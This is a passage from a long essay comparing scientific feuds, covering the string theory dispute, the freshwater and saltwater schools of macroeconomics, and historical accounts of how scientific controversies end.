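Since Rovelli was speaking against his own side's interest, his admission carries more weight than the same words from a string theorist. But it helps string theory only by comparison. If every approach fails the test, testability is no reason to prefer loops to strings, and nobody yet has good reason to believe either theory. Eight years earlier, in *A dialog on quantum gravity*, Rovelli had a fictional student tell her professor that loop gravity at least gives definite predictions of the numbers people would find if they could measure areas at the smallest scale. The two statements are compatible, because a prediction can be definite and still be impossible to check.

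String theorists also reply that the theory is testable in principle, though not yet in practice. Duff points out that nobody could test gravitational waves in 1916 or the Higgs boson in 1964, when theorists first proposed them. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because in those cases theorists had a fairly clear idea of what to look for and had to wait for instruments, whereas Gabriele Veneziano, another founder of string theory, says that progress towards a test of string theory depends on improving the theory itself.

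Susskind rejects the standard altogether and calls those who apply it the "Popperazzi". He thinks the landscape describes real universes and that physicists were wrong to expect the theory to single out ours. Critics see this as a way of making the theory safe from any possible evidence. Many string theorists dislike it too, among them the Nobel laureate David Gross, who still hopes for a unique solution. (Popper himself, as noted earlier, saw a use for stubbornness.)

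Woit made the most useful concession when he accepted in his book that much theoretical work is speculative, and that people pursuing a speculation are doing science if a large part of the scientific community finds it reasonable. This gives up the strong form of the charge but leaves the question of how long a community should pursue an idea without a test. Jagannathan, a physicist with no strong stake in string theory, reviewed Woit's and Smolin's books together in *Not Even Wrong* (2006) and called arguments about the definition of science "traps to avoid". He thought many physicists would be willing to wait a little longer than Woit and Smolin were, and twenty years later the theory still has no decisive test.

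### Whether string theorists think alike

Smolin's other complaint was about people and jobs. He thought that string theory deserved support, but that it had taken so large a share of the resources that equally promising ideas starved. For a young theorist, he wrote, it was "practically career suicide" not to join. He described seven traits of the string theory community:

1. Its members have enormous confidence in themselves and feel entitled, as part of an elite.
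2. They agree to an unusual degree on open questions, whether or not the evidence warrants it, and take their direction from a few leaders.
3. Some identify with the group as other people do with a religion or a political party.
4. They draw a sharp line between themselves and other experts.
5. They take little interest in the work and opinions of experts outside the group, and prefer to talk to each other.
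6. They read evidence optimistically, believe exaggerated results because others believe them, and seldom consider that the theory may be wrong.
7. They don't appreciate how much risk a research programme ought to involve.

The economist Paul Romer later turned the same list on macroeconomists.

Smolin supported the list mainly with his own experience, much of which Woit quotes in his 2006 review, also called *The Trouble With Physics*. People at string theory conferences asked Smolin what he was doing there. He says that the major conferences never invited speakers who worked on alternatives, and that friends told him he would belong only if he worked on whichever string problems were in fashion. He also describes how hiring can work against people with unpopular ideas even if nobody involved has bad character. Universities typically want letters from ten to fifteen experts before giving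 someone a permanent post, and a few negative letters can be enough for a rejection. Someone working on an unpopular idea may not find that many experts who understand it.

The letters are a plausible cause of conformity, but Smolin accuses string theorists of the listed traits without measuring them. The word "unusual" implies a comparison, yet he did not apply the same questions to solid-state physicists or to his own colleagues in loop quantum gravity. He gives no rule for how much agreement is too much. He also says that nearly all string theorists are more open-minded as individuals than as a group, which makes the charge hard to check by talking to them. Jagannathan notes that the cultish behaviour "seems not to have registered as a problem" in a book by Lisa Randall, a theorist well placed to watch the string community.

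Counts of hires would be better evidence. Someone would have to sort each year's new particle theory faculty by subfield and compare them with the applicants, because string theorists could get most of the jobs simply by being most of the candidates. Even if their share of the hires were clearly larger than their share of the applicants, that would not show why departments preferred them.

Polchinski (2007) replied to Smolin in an open letter, *Science or Sociology?*, that the concentration on strings was "a scientific judgement, made by a very diverse group of theorists". He pointed out that string theorists had adopted important ideas from outside, such as holography, in which a description of a region's boundary captures everything inside it. He admitted that sociological effects exist, since scientists are human, and thought it reasonable to worry that younger people trained only in strings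 would find it harder to move into other fields.

Polchinski also disputed specific claims in Smolin's book. Smolin had written that the 1998 discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating contradicted a prediction of string theory and caused a crisis. Polchinski replied that the supposed prediction held only if supersymmetry, a proposed pairing of each known particle with a partner, was exact. Physicists already knew that it could not be exact in nature. As an example of groupthink, Smolin had written that Polchinski and a co-author ignored the basic question of whether a certain theory exists. Polchinski replied that he and Smolin had discussed that question in detail while Smolin was writing the book. If Polchinski's account is accurate, Smolin mistook a considered disagreement for conformity in at least one case, and readers have reason to be careful with his anonymous anecdotes.

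Duff conceded that some string theorists are arrogant and unwilling to listen to unorthodox views. His main reply was to challenge the critics to produce a better theory, which he said nobody had done. In *String and M-theory* (Duff 2011), which grew out of the debate with Smolin and Cartwright, he added that string techniques had proved useful elsewhere in physics and mathematics, so the work was worthwhile even if no theory of everything came of it. Smolin answers this kind of argument by saying that whether a theory is useful to mathematicians is a separate question from whether it is true of nature.

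The physicist Sean Carroll (2006), in *The String Theory Backlash*, agreed with Duff's challenge and thought the critics were wrong about why people liked string theory. He wrote that they liked it for "intellectual reasons, not socio-psycho-political ones", and would change their minds if someone found a better idea. As evidence, he cited Green and Schwarz, who had worked on string theory for years in near isolation until their 1984 result persuaded other physicists.

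Woit, who was working in the field at the time, replied in the comments that the result mattered mostly because it persuaded Witten to work on strings full time. The two accounts are hard to separate, since Witten presumably had scientific reasons and other physicists had good reason to value his opinion. But a field in which most people rely on a few experts contains fewer independent judgements than its size suggests. Carroll's example also has a selection problem, because Green and Schwarz are famous for persisting until they succeeded, and physicists who quit shortly before they would have found something are unknown. Woit has said that students often wrote to him because they wanted to work on an alternative to string theory but could not see how to make a living at it.

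Carroll trusted tenure and the independence of university departments to protect some variety, and opposed hiring people in unpromising areas just to diversify the field. Smolin thought that when evidence does not force agreement, a scientific community should encourage people to reach different conclusions. They could have agreed on every fact about hiring and still disagreed about how a community should divide its effort when nobody knows the answer.

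### Fighting over the boundary of science

Sophie Ritson and Kristian Camilleri studied the dispute by reading what the participants published, including books, articles, blog posts and the 2007 debate. They analysed how each side defined good science and deliberately gave no verdict on the physics. Their central idea is boundary work, sociologist Thomas Gieryn's term for scientists arguing over what counts as science in order to gain or deny legitimacy. The label "science" brings jobs, money and respect, so people tend to draw the boundary to include themselves.

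The critics argued by comparison. Glashow invoked medieval theology, and the cosmologist Lawrence Krauss compared strings to intelligent design. Defenders answered with examples of good science that had once been untestable. Both sides also appealed to the virtues of a scientist, which could support either position. Daniel Friedan, a critic, said that scientists have a responsibility to recognise failure. Gross closed a conference talk in 2003 by quoting Churchill on never giving up. Each maxim is good advice in some situations, but neither man could use his to show that string theory was one of them.

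Ritson and Camilleri found it peculiar that string theorists, the dominant group, had to defend their own scientific credentials. In most quarrels of this kind, established scientists try to exclude a minority, such as parapsychologists or believers in cold fusion, by insisting on strict standards. Here the string theorists argued for a looser definition of science and the outsiders for a tighter one, so an observer who assumed the establishment was demanding rigour would have misidentified the two sides.

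The defenders had funding at stake as well as pride. Duff reported that two European research networks on string theory lost their funding shortly after the two books appeared, and he gave this as a reason to answer critics in public. The timing suggests a link, but he did not show that the books caused the loss, and as a string theorist he was not a neutral observer. Woit had openly urged funders to cut support for string theory.

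Reading arguments can show how people defend a position, but it can't establish whether departments hired unfairly or how many physicists agreed with either side. It can also make the two camps look more unified than they were. *The Many Dimensions of the String Theory Wars*, a doctoral thesis, sorts the points of conflict into philosophy, sociology, technology and methodology, and finds a variety of positions on each instead of two opposing sides. The critics 't Hooft and Woit disagreed about testability, and the string theorists Gross and Susskind disagreed about the multiverse.

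### The Large Hadron Collider and the surveys

String theorists once hoped for evidence from an accelerator. Supersymmetry is separate from string theory but closely connected to it, and Witten called it a "genuine prediction" of strings. In 2000 Schwarz expected the LHC to be able to detect some of the partner particles that supersymmetry predicts, but it has not found any.

Before the LHC started, supporters had said that finding partners would show they were on the right track, but that failing to find them would not refute the theory, since the partners might be too heavy for the LHC to make. Critics called this a way of making the theory immune to evidence. Probability theory supports part of each view. If a discovery would have raised someone's confidence, failing to make it has to lower that confidence, by an amount that depends on how strongly the person expected the discovery. Suppose,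 using invented numbers, that a physicist gave string theory a 50% chance before the search and thought that partners would appear only if it was true. If she also thought that a true string theory gave the LHC a 60% chance of finding them, her confidence should fall to about 29%. If she had put that chance at 10%, it should fall only to about 47%. This is why Schwarz's expectation matters. He had also said in 1998 that he would not abandon the theory if supersymmetry turned out to be absent, because he thought no other mathematical structure could combine quantum mechanics with relativity. His position was consistent, but it meant the experiment could never have changed his mind very much.

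Two recent polls make it easier than it was in 2006 to say how physicists in general see the matter. *Big Mysteries Survey* (Afshordi, Halper and colleagues, 2026) reports on a poll that the American Physical Society's magazine ran online from July to September 2025, which drew 1,675 responses from the magazine's readers and members of the society. The last question asked for the best candidate for a theory of quantum gravity. *Copenhagen Survey on Black Holes and Fundamental Physics* (Chen, Halper and Afshordi, 2025) reports on an earlier poll, which put much the same question to people at a conference on black holes in August 2024. Of 151 participants, 85 returned the form, and 78 gave a single answer to this question.

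| Answer | Magazine poll, 2025 | Copenhagen conference, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| No opinion | 28.7% | 24% |
| String theory | 18.9% | 21% |
| Gravity is not quantum | 17.7% | 9% |
| Loop quantum gravity | 12.7% | 6% |
| Asymptotic safety | 5.3% | 8% |
| Other listed quantum approaches | 5.1% | 5% |
| Something else | 11.5% | 27% |

String theory is the most popular named answer in both polls but falls far short of a majority in each. In the magazine poll, 45% of those who chose one of the listed quantum theories chose strings. This does not refute Smolin's claim that string theorists dominate their field, because most physicists work in other fields and do not sit on its hiring committees. Anyone who saw the magazine poll could answer it, so its percentages describe only those who chose to reply, not physicists in general. The conference sample is better defined but tiny. Asymptotic safety,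 another attempt at a quantum theory of gravity, beat loop quantum gravity there by six votes to five.

The magazine poll also bears indirectly on whether string theorists think alike. One question asked what happens to information that falls into a black hole. Of the 315 respondents who favoured string theory, 172 thought the information survives in the radiation the hole gives off. If support for string theory had been unrelated to this answer, about 96 would have. Conformity could produce this pattern, but so could a shared argument, since holography gives its supporters a reason to think the information survives. The other 45% of string supporters gave a different answer, which is some evidence against the view that they all think alike. However, many of these respondents may never have worked on string theory.

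Niayesh Afshordi, who led the survey, told the University of Waterloo that the divided answers show a frontier that is "genuinely alive". A large share of respondents had no opinion on quantum gravity, but this indifference is mostly among people who work on something else. Only 12 of the people who said they did research on gravity had no opinion, far fewer than expected by chance. In 2025 Chen and colleagues could still quote commentators at both extremes, one for whom string theory is "the only idea about quantum gravity with any substance" and another for whom it is dead.

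### How the case looks by the five signs

The opponents read each other's work. Polchinski went through Smolin's book and papers, picked out three proposals and explained why he thought each was wrong. He also attended talks on loop quantum gravity, and he could cite important string theory results by Smolin's colleagues at the Perimeter Institute in Canada. But he read Smolin mainly to refute him, and if Smolin is right about the conferences, the two sides had less contact there, where organizers choose whom to invite. The public hostility was also a poor guide to how people got on in person. Woit, who works one floor below Brian Greene, probably the best-known string theorist in America, told Nautilus that they had always been on friendly terms. Greene joked that he would give Woit a share of his increased book sales.

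Several people revised their views, though none of the leading figures changed sides. Glashow softened his tone and acknowledged that string theory had produced useful results in mathematics and quantum field theory, but he still insisted that it be tested. By 2012 Woit thought there was a reasonable case for continuing interest in the subject. Smolin reported in 2006 that he had begun to hear doubts from young string theorists, after years of hearing almost none. This is better than students holding exactly the views their teachers held, but it is one critic's impression.

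Evidence did little to settle the dispute. Nearly everyone agreed that string theory had no available test, but they drew opposite conclusions from that. The search for supersymmetry was the best opportunity to agree in advance on what a failure would mean. Supporters chose an interpretation that protected the theory, and their critics did not accept it.

Both sides had jobs and money at stake, so nobody in the quarrel could claim to be disinterested. Smolin wanted more support for approaches that included his own, and string theorists were defending their existing posts and grants. A string theorist who began to doubt the theory in mid-career would have had to accept that years of difficult training had been wasted. Woit is unusual in that his opinion hurt his career early, when nobody would hire him to do anything but strings and he left physics for mathematics.

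The disagreement became quieter but did not narrow much. Ritson and Camilleri already saw signs in 2015 that it was subsiding, and noted that many string theorists had at least temporarily set unification aside to work on problems in cosmology and quantum field theory. Abhishek Agarwal, a physicist who has worked on strings, told Nautilus that most current research in the field grew out of a mathematical correspondence between string theory and ordinary quantum field theory, found in 1997, rather than the search for a theory of everything. According to Agarwal, even Woit thinks well of that work. The two sides therefore found something they could both respect, much as Randall Collins's account of new discoveries would suggest, but whether strings describe nature is about as open a question as it was when Glashow complained.

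## Case study of the schools of macroeconomics

Macroeconomists, who study recessions, inflation and unemployment, have feuded since the 1970s even though they get new figures every month, whereas string theorists and their critics have had almost no data to argue over.

### Fresh water and salt water

In 1976 the economist Robert Hall sorted his colleagues into two schools (his passage is reproduced on the blog Conversable Economist). "Fresh water" economists traced recessions mainly to shifts in supply, or what the economy can produce, and thought that government could do essentially nothing about the level of economic activity. "Salt water" economists traced recessions to shifts in demand, or how much people and firms want to spend, and thought that government could influence demand, at least through monetary policy, the central bank's control of money and interest rates. The schools were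 named for where most of their members worked, the freshwater economists near the Great Lakes and the saltwater economists near the coasts.

Hall called the division a "gross oversimplification." In a footnote, he graded individual economists by salinity, comparing Thomas Sargent to distilled water, Robert Lucas to Lake Michigan, and Arthur Okun to the Salton Sea, a Californian lake saltier than the ocean.

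The division between these schools replaced an older one between Keynesians and monetarists. In the 1950s, Keynesians, who followed John Maynard Keynes in blaming depressions on too little demand, typically doubted that money had much to do with the business cycle. Monetarists such as Milton Friedman insisted that it did. By 1976 the monetarists had won that argument, and Hall found their view widely held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. But freshwater economists had by then come to believe that monetary policy has no effect on output or jobs. An observer who saw only that macroeconomists were still arguing about money would have missed that one dispute had ended and a nearly opposite one had begun.

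### The Lucas critique and the 1970s

The freshwater attack on Keynesian economics relied on an argument now known as the Lucas critique. Keynesians estimated from past data how inflation and unemployment moved together, and used the estimate to advise governments. Lucas objected that the estimate depends on what people expected under the old policy, so it may fail once the policy changes.

Suppose that unemployment is normally 6%, and that it falls by half a point for each point of inflation above what people expect:

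unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If people expect 2% inflation and get 6%, the four-point difference lowers unemployment by two points, to 4%. Once they expect 6% inflation, unemployment returns to 6%, but inflation stays at 6%. The government could lower unemployment to 4% again by raising inflation to 10%, but only until people expected that too. An economist whose data all came from years when people expected 2% inflation would see unemployment fall by half a point for each extra point of inflation, and might well conclude that the government could keep unemployment at 4% permanently.

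At a 1978 conference, Lucas and Sargent explained why surprises should matter (*After the Phillips Curve*, Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, 1978). In their theory, a producer learns his own price before he learns everyone else's. When all prices rise unexpectedly, he mistakes part of the rise for an increase in the relative value of what he sells, so he produces more. Because many producers make this mistake at once, total output rises. But a central bank can't surprise people on average, so it can't use their mistakes to keep output high. Lucas and Sargent concluded that an active monetary policy would do no better on average than letting the money supply grow at a fixed rate.

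Lucas and Sargent claimed that the 1970s had put Keynesian models to "a decisive test". Models of the late 1960s had implied that the United States could have 4% unemployment if it accepted 4% inflation. In 1977 both rates were about 7%. They called this "econometric failure on a grand scale".

It was a failure of the fixed trade-off, but it supported the freshwater theory less than they suggested. A Keynesian could add expected inflation to the equation, as in the example above, and still believe that demand drives recessions. Keynesians could also point to the jump in oil prices as an explanation. At the same conference Geoffrey Moore, who studied business cycles, showed that slow growth still brought inflation down, in the United States and in six other countries taken together, but that American consumer prices now responded much later. He estimated that the delay had grown from about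 one month in 1948 to about eighteen months in 1978. With a delay that long, inflation can keep rising through most of a slump, and people may conclude that the slump has no effect on it.

Lucas and Sargent neither expected many Keynesians to convert nor thought they should. They wrote that a theoretical framework is always broader than any particular set of equations, so its supporters can hope to find better equations. Their own view was that only unexpected changes in money affect output, while Keynesians held that predictable changes do too. In a footnote, they made the more important concession that data from an economy whose statistical behaviour never changes cannot in general distinguish the two views. Economists needed a sharp change of policy to tell them apart.

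Policymakers could not wait for a usable theory. Frank Morris, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, told the conference that officials were working in "at least a partial vacuum of economic theory". His only complaint about Lucas and Sargent was that they promised a usable system in ten years, when he would be about to retire.

### The disinflation of 1979–82

Paul Volcker became chairman of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, in August 1979 and set out to bring inflation down. Romer (2016) reports in *The Trouble with Macroeconomics* that the real interest rate (the interest rate minus inflation) rose from roughly zero to about 5%, and that two recessions followed. In the first, output fell 2.2% and unemployment rose from 6.3% to 7.8%, and in the second, output fell 2.9% and unemployment rose from 7.2% to 10.8%. Inflation dropped abruptly and stayed lower.

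Saltwater economists had an easy explanation, which was that the central bank had raised interest rates, cutting demand and causing a recession that helped bring inflation down.

Freshwater economists could not all explain the recessions in the same way. In Lucas and Sargent's theory, an unexpected tightening can cause a recession, just as an unexpected loosening can cause a boom. In the worked example, if people expect 10% inflation and the central bank delivers 4%, unemployment rises by three points. If they believe the bank's announcement and expect 4% from the start, unemployment doesn't rise. Someone who held this theory could therefore say that the recessions were deep because people did not believe Volcker. This explanation is reasonable but hard to refute, because economists have to infer what people believed from surveys and market prices.

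The real business cycle model, which Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott introduced in 1982, was in more trouble. In this model money affects only prices, and recessions come from falls in productivity. Its users measure productivity as the part of a change in output that changes in labour and capital don't explain. If output falls by 3% and measured inputs fall by 2%, the remaining 1% counts as a fall in productivity. But a firm with too few orders may keep workers who have little to do, so a fall in demand can look like a fall in productivity. Defenders of the model would also have to explain why productivity fell twice just as the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates. Prescott nevertheless told his students that "postal economics" was more central to understanding the economy than monetary economics.

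So the disinflation was strong evidence against Prescott's position and much weaker evidence against Lucas's. An outsider who treated the freshwater school as one camp would have missed this difference. The disinflation did not change Prescott's mind, and Romer accuses Lucas and Sargent of defending Prescott and each other when they should have criticised.

### A shared model, and the crisis

In August 2008 Olivier Blanchard, a saltwater economist at MIT, declared the feud over in *The State of Macro* (Blanchard, 2008). He recalled a time when researchers had either ignored each other or fought bitterly. Freshwater economists had accused their opponents of clinging to discredited theories, and saltwater economists had answered that the other side ignored basic facts in pursuit of a beautiful but irrelevant model. In his view, freshwater tools had since prevailed, but the models now had to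 account for the facts that saltwater economists cared about. Woodford (2009), in *Convergence in Macroeconomics*, likewise found fewer fundamental disagreements than in past decades.

The model they had in mind, called the New Keynesian model, starts from the real business cycle model and adds two imperfections. Firms have some power over their own prices, and they change them only occasionally. Because prices adjust slowly, the central bank can influence output by changing the real interest rate. The simplest version has one equation for demand, one for inflation and one for how the central bank sets interest rates. Larger versions belong to a family called dynamic stochastic general equilibrium (DSGE) models, which derive the path of a whole economy from the choices households and firms make as random shocks hit them.

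Economists can share a model and still disagree about the economy. The New Keynesian model behaves almost like Prescott's if prices hardly stick, but gives the central bank a lot of power if they stick a great deal. Both schools can therefore use it with different numbers. Conversable Economist describes this as progress, because it lets economists argue about particular numbers instead of whole systems.

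That helps only if data can determine the numbers, and Romer argues that often they can't. He illustrates the problem with a scatter plot of wages and hours worked. An economist who assumes that the supply of labour does not respond to wages gets one estimate of how employers respond to them. An economist who makes a different assumption about supply gets another estimate from the same points, and the data can't show which is right. The problem is worse in larger models. By Romer's count, a system of seven variables has 49 unknown numbers and only seven equations to determine them, so economists must get the other 42 from somewhere else. They usually use "priors", which are starting beliefs about the likely values. Blanchard, who admired these models, admitted in 2008 that the priors often just repeat those of earlier authors and have little basis in fact. Two economists with different priors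 could run the same program on the same data and each get back roughly what they already believed.

A few weeks after Blanchard's paper appeared, the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed and the financial crisis became acute. In September 2009 Paul Krugman, a saltwater economist who had recently won the Nobel Prize, wrote in the New York Times Magazine that his profession had mistaken mathematical beauty for truth. John Cochrane of the University of Chicago replied that Krugman was throwing away decades of research and had resorted to personal attacks. Krugman thought that the crash discredited the theory that financial markets are efficient. Cochrane answered that nobody had foreseen the crash, which was what the theory predicted. They also disagreed about whether the government could revive output by borrowing and spending, which economists had debated since Keynes.

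The two schools' agreement on how to write a model had therefore hidden some disagreement about what governments should do in a deep slump. The shared model could not settle the question because it included little about banks. Blanchard later admitted that the profession had missed how complex and important the financial system was.

### Romer's comparison with string theory

Romer, known for his work on economic growth, took the opposite view to Blanchard. In "The Trouble with Macroeconomics" (2016), he wrote that the field had been getting worse for more than three decades. The title echoes Lee Smolin's *The Trouble with Physics*, and Romer reproduced Smolin's list of seven traits of string theorists because he thought they fitted many macroeconomists just as well.

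Romer also proposed a mechanism, in which a few talented people earn respect for real advances in mathematical modelling, and colleagues begin to defer to them and work on what they recommend. The leaders' guidance then coordinates everyone's efforts, which in a healthy science is the role of evidence, and researchers set aside facts that conflict with the leaders' theory. He named Lucas, Prescott and Sargent as the leaders in macroeconomics, and traced their loyalty to each other to the 1970s, when Keynesians had met their good early work with sarcasm and dismissal. If he is right, the saltwater side's rudeness helped to create the camp it later complained about.

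Romer's best example is a lecture that Lucas gave in 2003, in which he endorsed Prescott's estimate that shocks to productivity cause 84% of the ups and downs in output. Cochrane had already shown that the estimate had a standard error of about 70 percentage points, so the data were compatible with any share from none to all. Romer's charge that Lucas overstated the evidence is convincing. But Romer also says the only explanation he can see is that Lucas was supporting a friend, which does not follow, because Lucas may have believed the estimate. Lucas wrote in 2013 that he had meant only the postwar United States, and that he accepted a monetary explanation of both the Great Depression and the slump of 2008–09.

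The rest of Romer's evidence comes from his own experience. Some economists agreed with him in private but would not say so in public, and a friend of Lucas told him, "you are killing Bob". Romer thought he could speak out because he had left academia and no longer cared about publishing in leading journals. According to Business Standard's *The rebel economist who blew up macroeconomics*, he decided to speak out after watching a documentary about the Church of Scientology. Fear of retaliation could explain why so few colleagues joined him, but they may also have thought he was wrong. Romer himself placed his view at the extreme pessimistic end of what economists were saying.

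Like Smolin, Romer didn't measure any of the seven traits or compare the group he criticized with one he considered healthy. The list seems to fit two very different fields, which may mean that Smolin had found a general way for sciences to go wrong, or that the list is loose enough to fit any confident group with admired leaders. Romer could have distinguished between these explanations by checking whether the list also fits a field that nearly everyone thinks is doing well, such as molecular biology. Anyone who applies the list to a third field can run the same test.

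Paul Romer's tone in "The Trouble With Macroeconomics" made the paper part of the feud. He renamed his opponents' random shocks after gremlins, trolls and phlogiston (a substance that early chemists wrongly thought escaped from burning things), and he compared loyal macroeconomists to doctors who protect a colleague's false claim that vaccines cause autism.

Several of the replies were about the comparison with physics. Information Transfer Economics' *Macro is not like string theory* (2016) called it "completely off base", though its writer had once seen a resemblance, since both fields have impressive mathematics with little connection to data. The post adopted the economics blogger Noah Smith's point that physicists suffer from having theories that work too well, while macroeconomists have almost none that work. PRIME's *Macroeconomics*, from a group sympathetic to Keynes, agreed that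 both fields were in trouble but argued that their troubles were different and that Romer could have been kinder about string theory. A mostly admiring post on the blog Angry Bear, *Paul Romer on “The Trouble With Macroecomics”*, defended older Keynesians such as Robert Solow and James Tobin, whom Romer had elsewhere partly blamed. It argued that they had not developed the large models he was criticising.

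These replies do not refute his complaint about evidence, although part of it is unfair. He mocked a well-known DSGE model by Frank Smets and Rafael Wouters in which "monetary policy shocks" explain little of the change in output. In such models, a shock is a departure from the central bank's usual rule. Departures can matter little even when the rule matters a great deal, just as a driver's occasional swerves may explain little about a car's route.

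### Two fields that are hard to test

A year earlier, Smith had compared the two fields in *Macro theory vs. string theory* (2015), a post on his blog, Noahpinion. He argued that both are testable in principle but very hard to test in practice. A big enough particle collider could show whether particles are strings. Economists could test theories of recessions by observing many planets that do not trade with each other, or by having a world government try out policies at random. Nobody can run these tests, so in both fields several theories that fit the same data survive.

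Smith thought the big difference between macroeconomics and string theory is how much harm a mistake can do. Nobody is poorer if string theory turns out to be wrong, but a government that follows the wrong theory of recessions can ruin millions of people. When the stakes are high and the evidence is weak, ordinary pressures such as conformity and political bias may decide which theory governments act on. When a reader raised Smolin's complaint that string theory draws physicists away from other ideas, Smith conceded that this was a loss, though not a major one.

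The fields differ more in testability than Smith's thought experiments suggest. String theorists are still waiting for their first decisive observation, but macroeconomists occasionally get a natural experiment, in which one thing changes sharply while much else stays the same. Paul Romer wants them to rely on such events even if it means throwing away most of the data. As a student, he was impressed by Friedman and Anna Schwartz's account of how a change in bank regulation caused a recession in the 1930s. Later work by Christina and David Romer suggested that this episode was less clean than it had looked, and Paul Romer came to rely mainly on the Volcker disinflation. Economists arguing about one episode can check each other's facts much more easily than they can check a prior inside a large model. But natural experiments are rare and nobody can repeat them, so economists may learn a good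 deal about tight money and still know little about, say, government spending in a slump.

### After the inflation of 2021–23

The next large event was the inflation that followed the pandemic, which reached about 9% in the United States in mid-2022 and fell to about 3% within a year. Unemployment stayed below 4% as inflation fell, whereas under Volcker unemployment had risen above 10%. Economists who stress expectations can say that people trusted the central bank this time. Those who stress supply can say that much of the inflation came from shortages that went away. Both explanations can be true, so economists disagree about how much each contributed.

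The best-known American quarrel of 2021 was between two saltwater economists, Paul Krugman and Lawrence Summers, so it did not follow the old division between the schools. Summers warned that the government's pandemic spending would cause serious inflation. Krugman expected little, and in 2022 he published a column admitting that he had been wrong.

Blanchard (2025), in *Convergence?*, returned to his old claim and this time asked other people. He wrote to 50 prominent macroeconomists, and 27 answered.

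| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Has the profession largely converged on methods and main mechanisms? | 17 | 6 |
| Are slow-moving prices or wages essential to explaining fluctuations? | 24 | 3 |
| If it is converging, is the direction right? | 17 | 6 |

The middle row is the most striking because it concerns substance. In the 1980s the two schools fought over whether slow-moving prices mattered, and hardly anyone in this sample now denies that they do, but several respondents were uneasy about assuming this, and one called the assumption "a crutch". They agreed much less about what causes recessions. One thought the profession was "more divided than ever" on this question, and another described the profession as complacent, like physics in the late nineteenth century, shortly before relativity and quantum theory overturned it.

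Blanchard was more positive than the median comment. He stood by his verdict of 2008 and told his colleagues to stop "self-flagellating". He argued that even the disputes over the recent inflation were mostly about the relative size of effects, and that economists conducted them with shared methods. He asked the chatbot Claude for eight marks of a mature science and awarded macroeconomics seven and a half, taking off half a point for predictive power. That weakness matters more than half a point, because a field with limited power to predict has few ways to show that its consensus is correct. When he presented the paper, Kristin Forbes suggested that people in finance would judge the profession more harshly for missing both the crisis and the inflation. According to the NBER summary of the discussion, Blanchard conceded that most economists had missed the crisis but replied that some had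 foreseen the inflation.

### How far the feud healed

Contact between opponents improved, partly because institutions helped. Blanchard thinks the schools could well have split for good in the late 1970s if the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), which runs conferences for economists from many universities, had not kept bringing them together. He gives much of the credit to Hall, who ran its programme on economic fluctuations for many years. From 1986 the bureau also held a yearly macroeconomics conference where critics discussed each paper, and it published the discussions. The first volume contained a real business cycle paper and one by Blanchard and Summers on the lasting effects of low demand. Discussions were sometimes harsh. In 2004 Ellen McGrattan, from the freshwater side, strongly attacked a paper arguing that the real business cycle model did not fit the facts. Blanchard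 once edited the series and may overrate it, but string theorists and their critics had no comparable conference.

Economists on both sides also changed their positions. Saltwater economists accepted that a model has to specify how people form expectations and make choices. Lucas published work on slow-moving prices in 2007, and his 2013 comments are far from the claim that money has no real effects. Economists changed what they put in their models without having to switch sides publicly, and Blanchard reports that by the 2000s the old labels had become largely irrelevant to research on prices.

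Macroeconomists did less well at agreeing beforehand on what would count as evidence. Lucas and Sargent declared the 1970s a decisive test after the results were in, and before Volcker began to bring inflation down, nobody had written down what a large or small loss of output would imply for the competing theories. Blanchard sees more attention now to whether data can separate one cause from another, so the two sides at least share terms for explaining why a study doesn't convince them.

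Career pressure is a subtler problem here than in string theory, because it now pushes economists to use the common model. Blanchard complains that some journal editors expect every paper to include a model of the whole economy, even when the paper is about one small part of it. Most central banks have also built DSGE models and employ people to run them. A young economist who doubts the approach therefore has good reason to use its terms anyway, and some of the agreement in published papers may exist only because economists need it to get published.

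The disagreement has narrowed from whether demand and money matter at all to how much they matter and through which channels. Part of this narrowing came from evidence, above all the disinflation. But Blanchard acknowledges that he wrote only to researchers within a broad mainstream, most of them connected with the NBER. His sample left out economists who reject the mainstream altogether, so the survey can't show how much of the narrowing came from persuasion and how much from critics ending up outside the group whose opinions count.

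## Comparative histories of how scientific feuds have ended

In most feuds that have gone quiet, as in the one in macroeconomics, it is unclear whether the critics were persuaded or just dropped out. It therefore helps to look at disputes whose endings historians and sociologists have studied closely.

### Kinds of ending

*Scientific controversies* (Engelhardt and Caplan, 1987) collects essays on how such disputes end, with case studies of nuclear power, workplace safety, the supposed cancer drug Laetrile, and whether homosexuality is a disease. One contributor, the philosopher Ernan McMullin, distinguished disputes that end through argument and evidence, those that end through authority or negotiation, and those that are abandoned. The string theory dispute, which subsided without being settled, comes closest to the third kind.

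Psychiatry's dispute over whether homosexuality was a mental disorder is a clear example of an ending by authority. In 1973 the trustees of the American Psychiatric Association removed homosexuality from its list of disorders. Opponents forced a referendum of the members, and 58% of those who voted upheld the decision. The vote determined what the association's diagnostic manual would say, but it could not show whether the trustees were right. Many members presumably voted on the evidence, though, so endings by authority and by evidence can overlap.

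Beauchamp (1987), in *Ethical theory and the problem of closure*, pointed out that "closure" can mean either that a controversy was finally resolved or that it stopped short of the truth. He listed five ways a controversy can end: sound argument, consensus, procedure, negotiation, and natural death. All five may look the same to outsiders, because the arguing stops in each case.

The philosopher Marcelo Dascal thinks both lists put too much weight on agreement. In *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics*, he argues that people can stop arguing without agreeing and still have learned what their differences were, and that they often clear the way for a position neither side held. He also says productive controversies spread to other questions. The economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo began with the corn laws, which restricted grain imports into England, and were soon arguing about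 profits, wages, luxury goods and whether economic theory should look for one cause or several. Alfred Wegener's argument for continental drift relied heavily on similarities between living things on continents that are now far apart. Geologists accepted a much modified version of his theory some sixty years later, largely because of magnetism in old rocks, and by Dascal's account the puzzle about living things was still unsolved.

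If Dascal is right, an outsider should be careful with the last of the five signs, whether the disputed question narrows, because a dispute that is spreading to questions of method may be either entrenched or moving toward a good ending.

A feud can do good even when the person who started it turns out to be wrong. In 1961 the chemist Herbert Brown, a future Nobel laureate, attacked the popular idea of "non-classical" ions, short-lived charged molecules in which an unusual kind of bond spreads the charge over several carbon atoms. Goodwin reports in *Resolving a Controversy* that Brown complained chemists were less careful when invoking these ions than in the rest of their subject. Brown called what followed a "holy war". He and his followers criticised the evidence for the ions and offered other explanations of the same reactions. Better measurements supported the ions, and in 2013, after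 Brown's death, chemists published a crystal structure of the most disputed one. By then the case for the ions was much stronger than in 1961, partly because their supporters had had to answer Brown.
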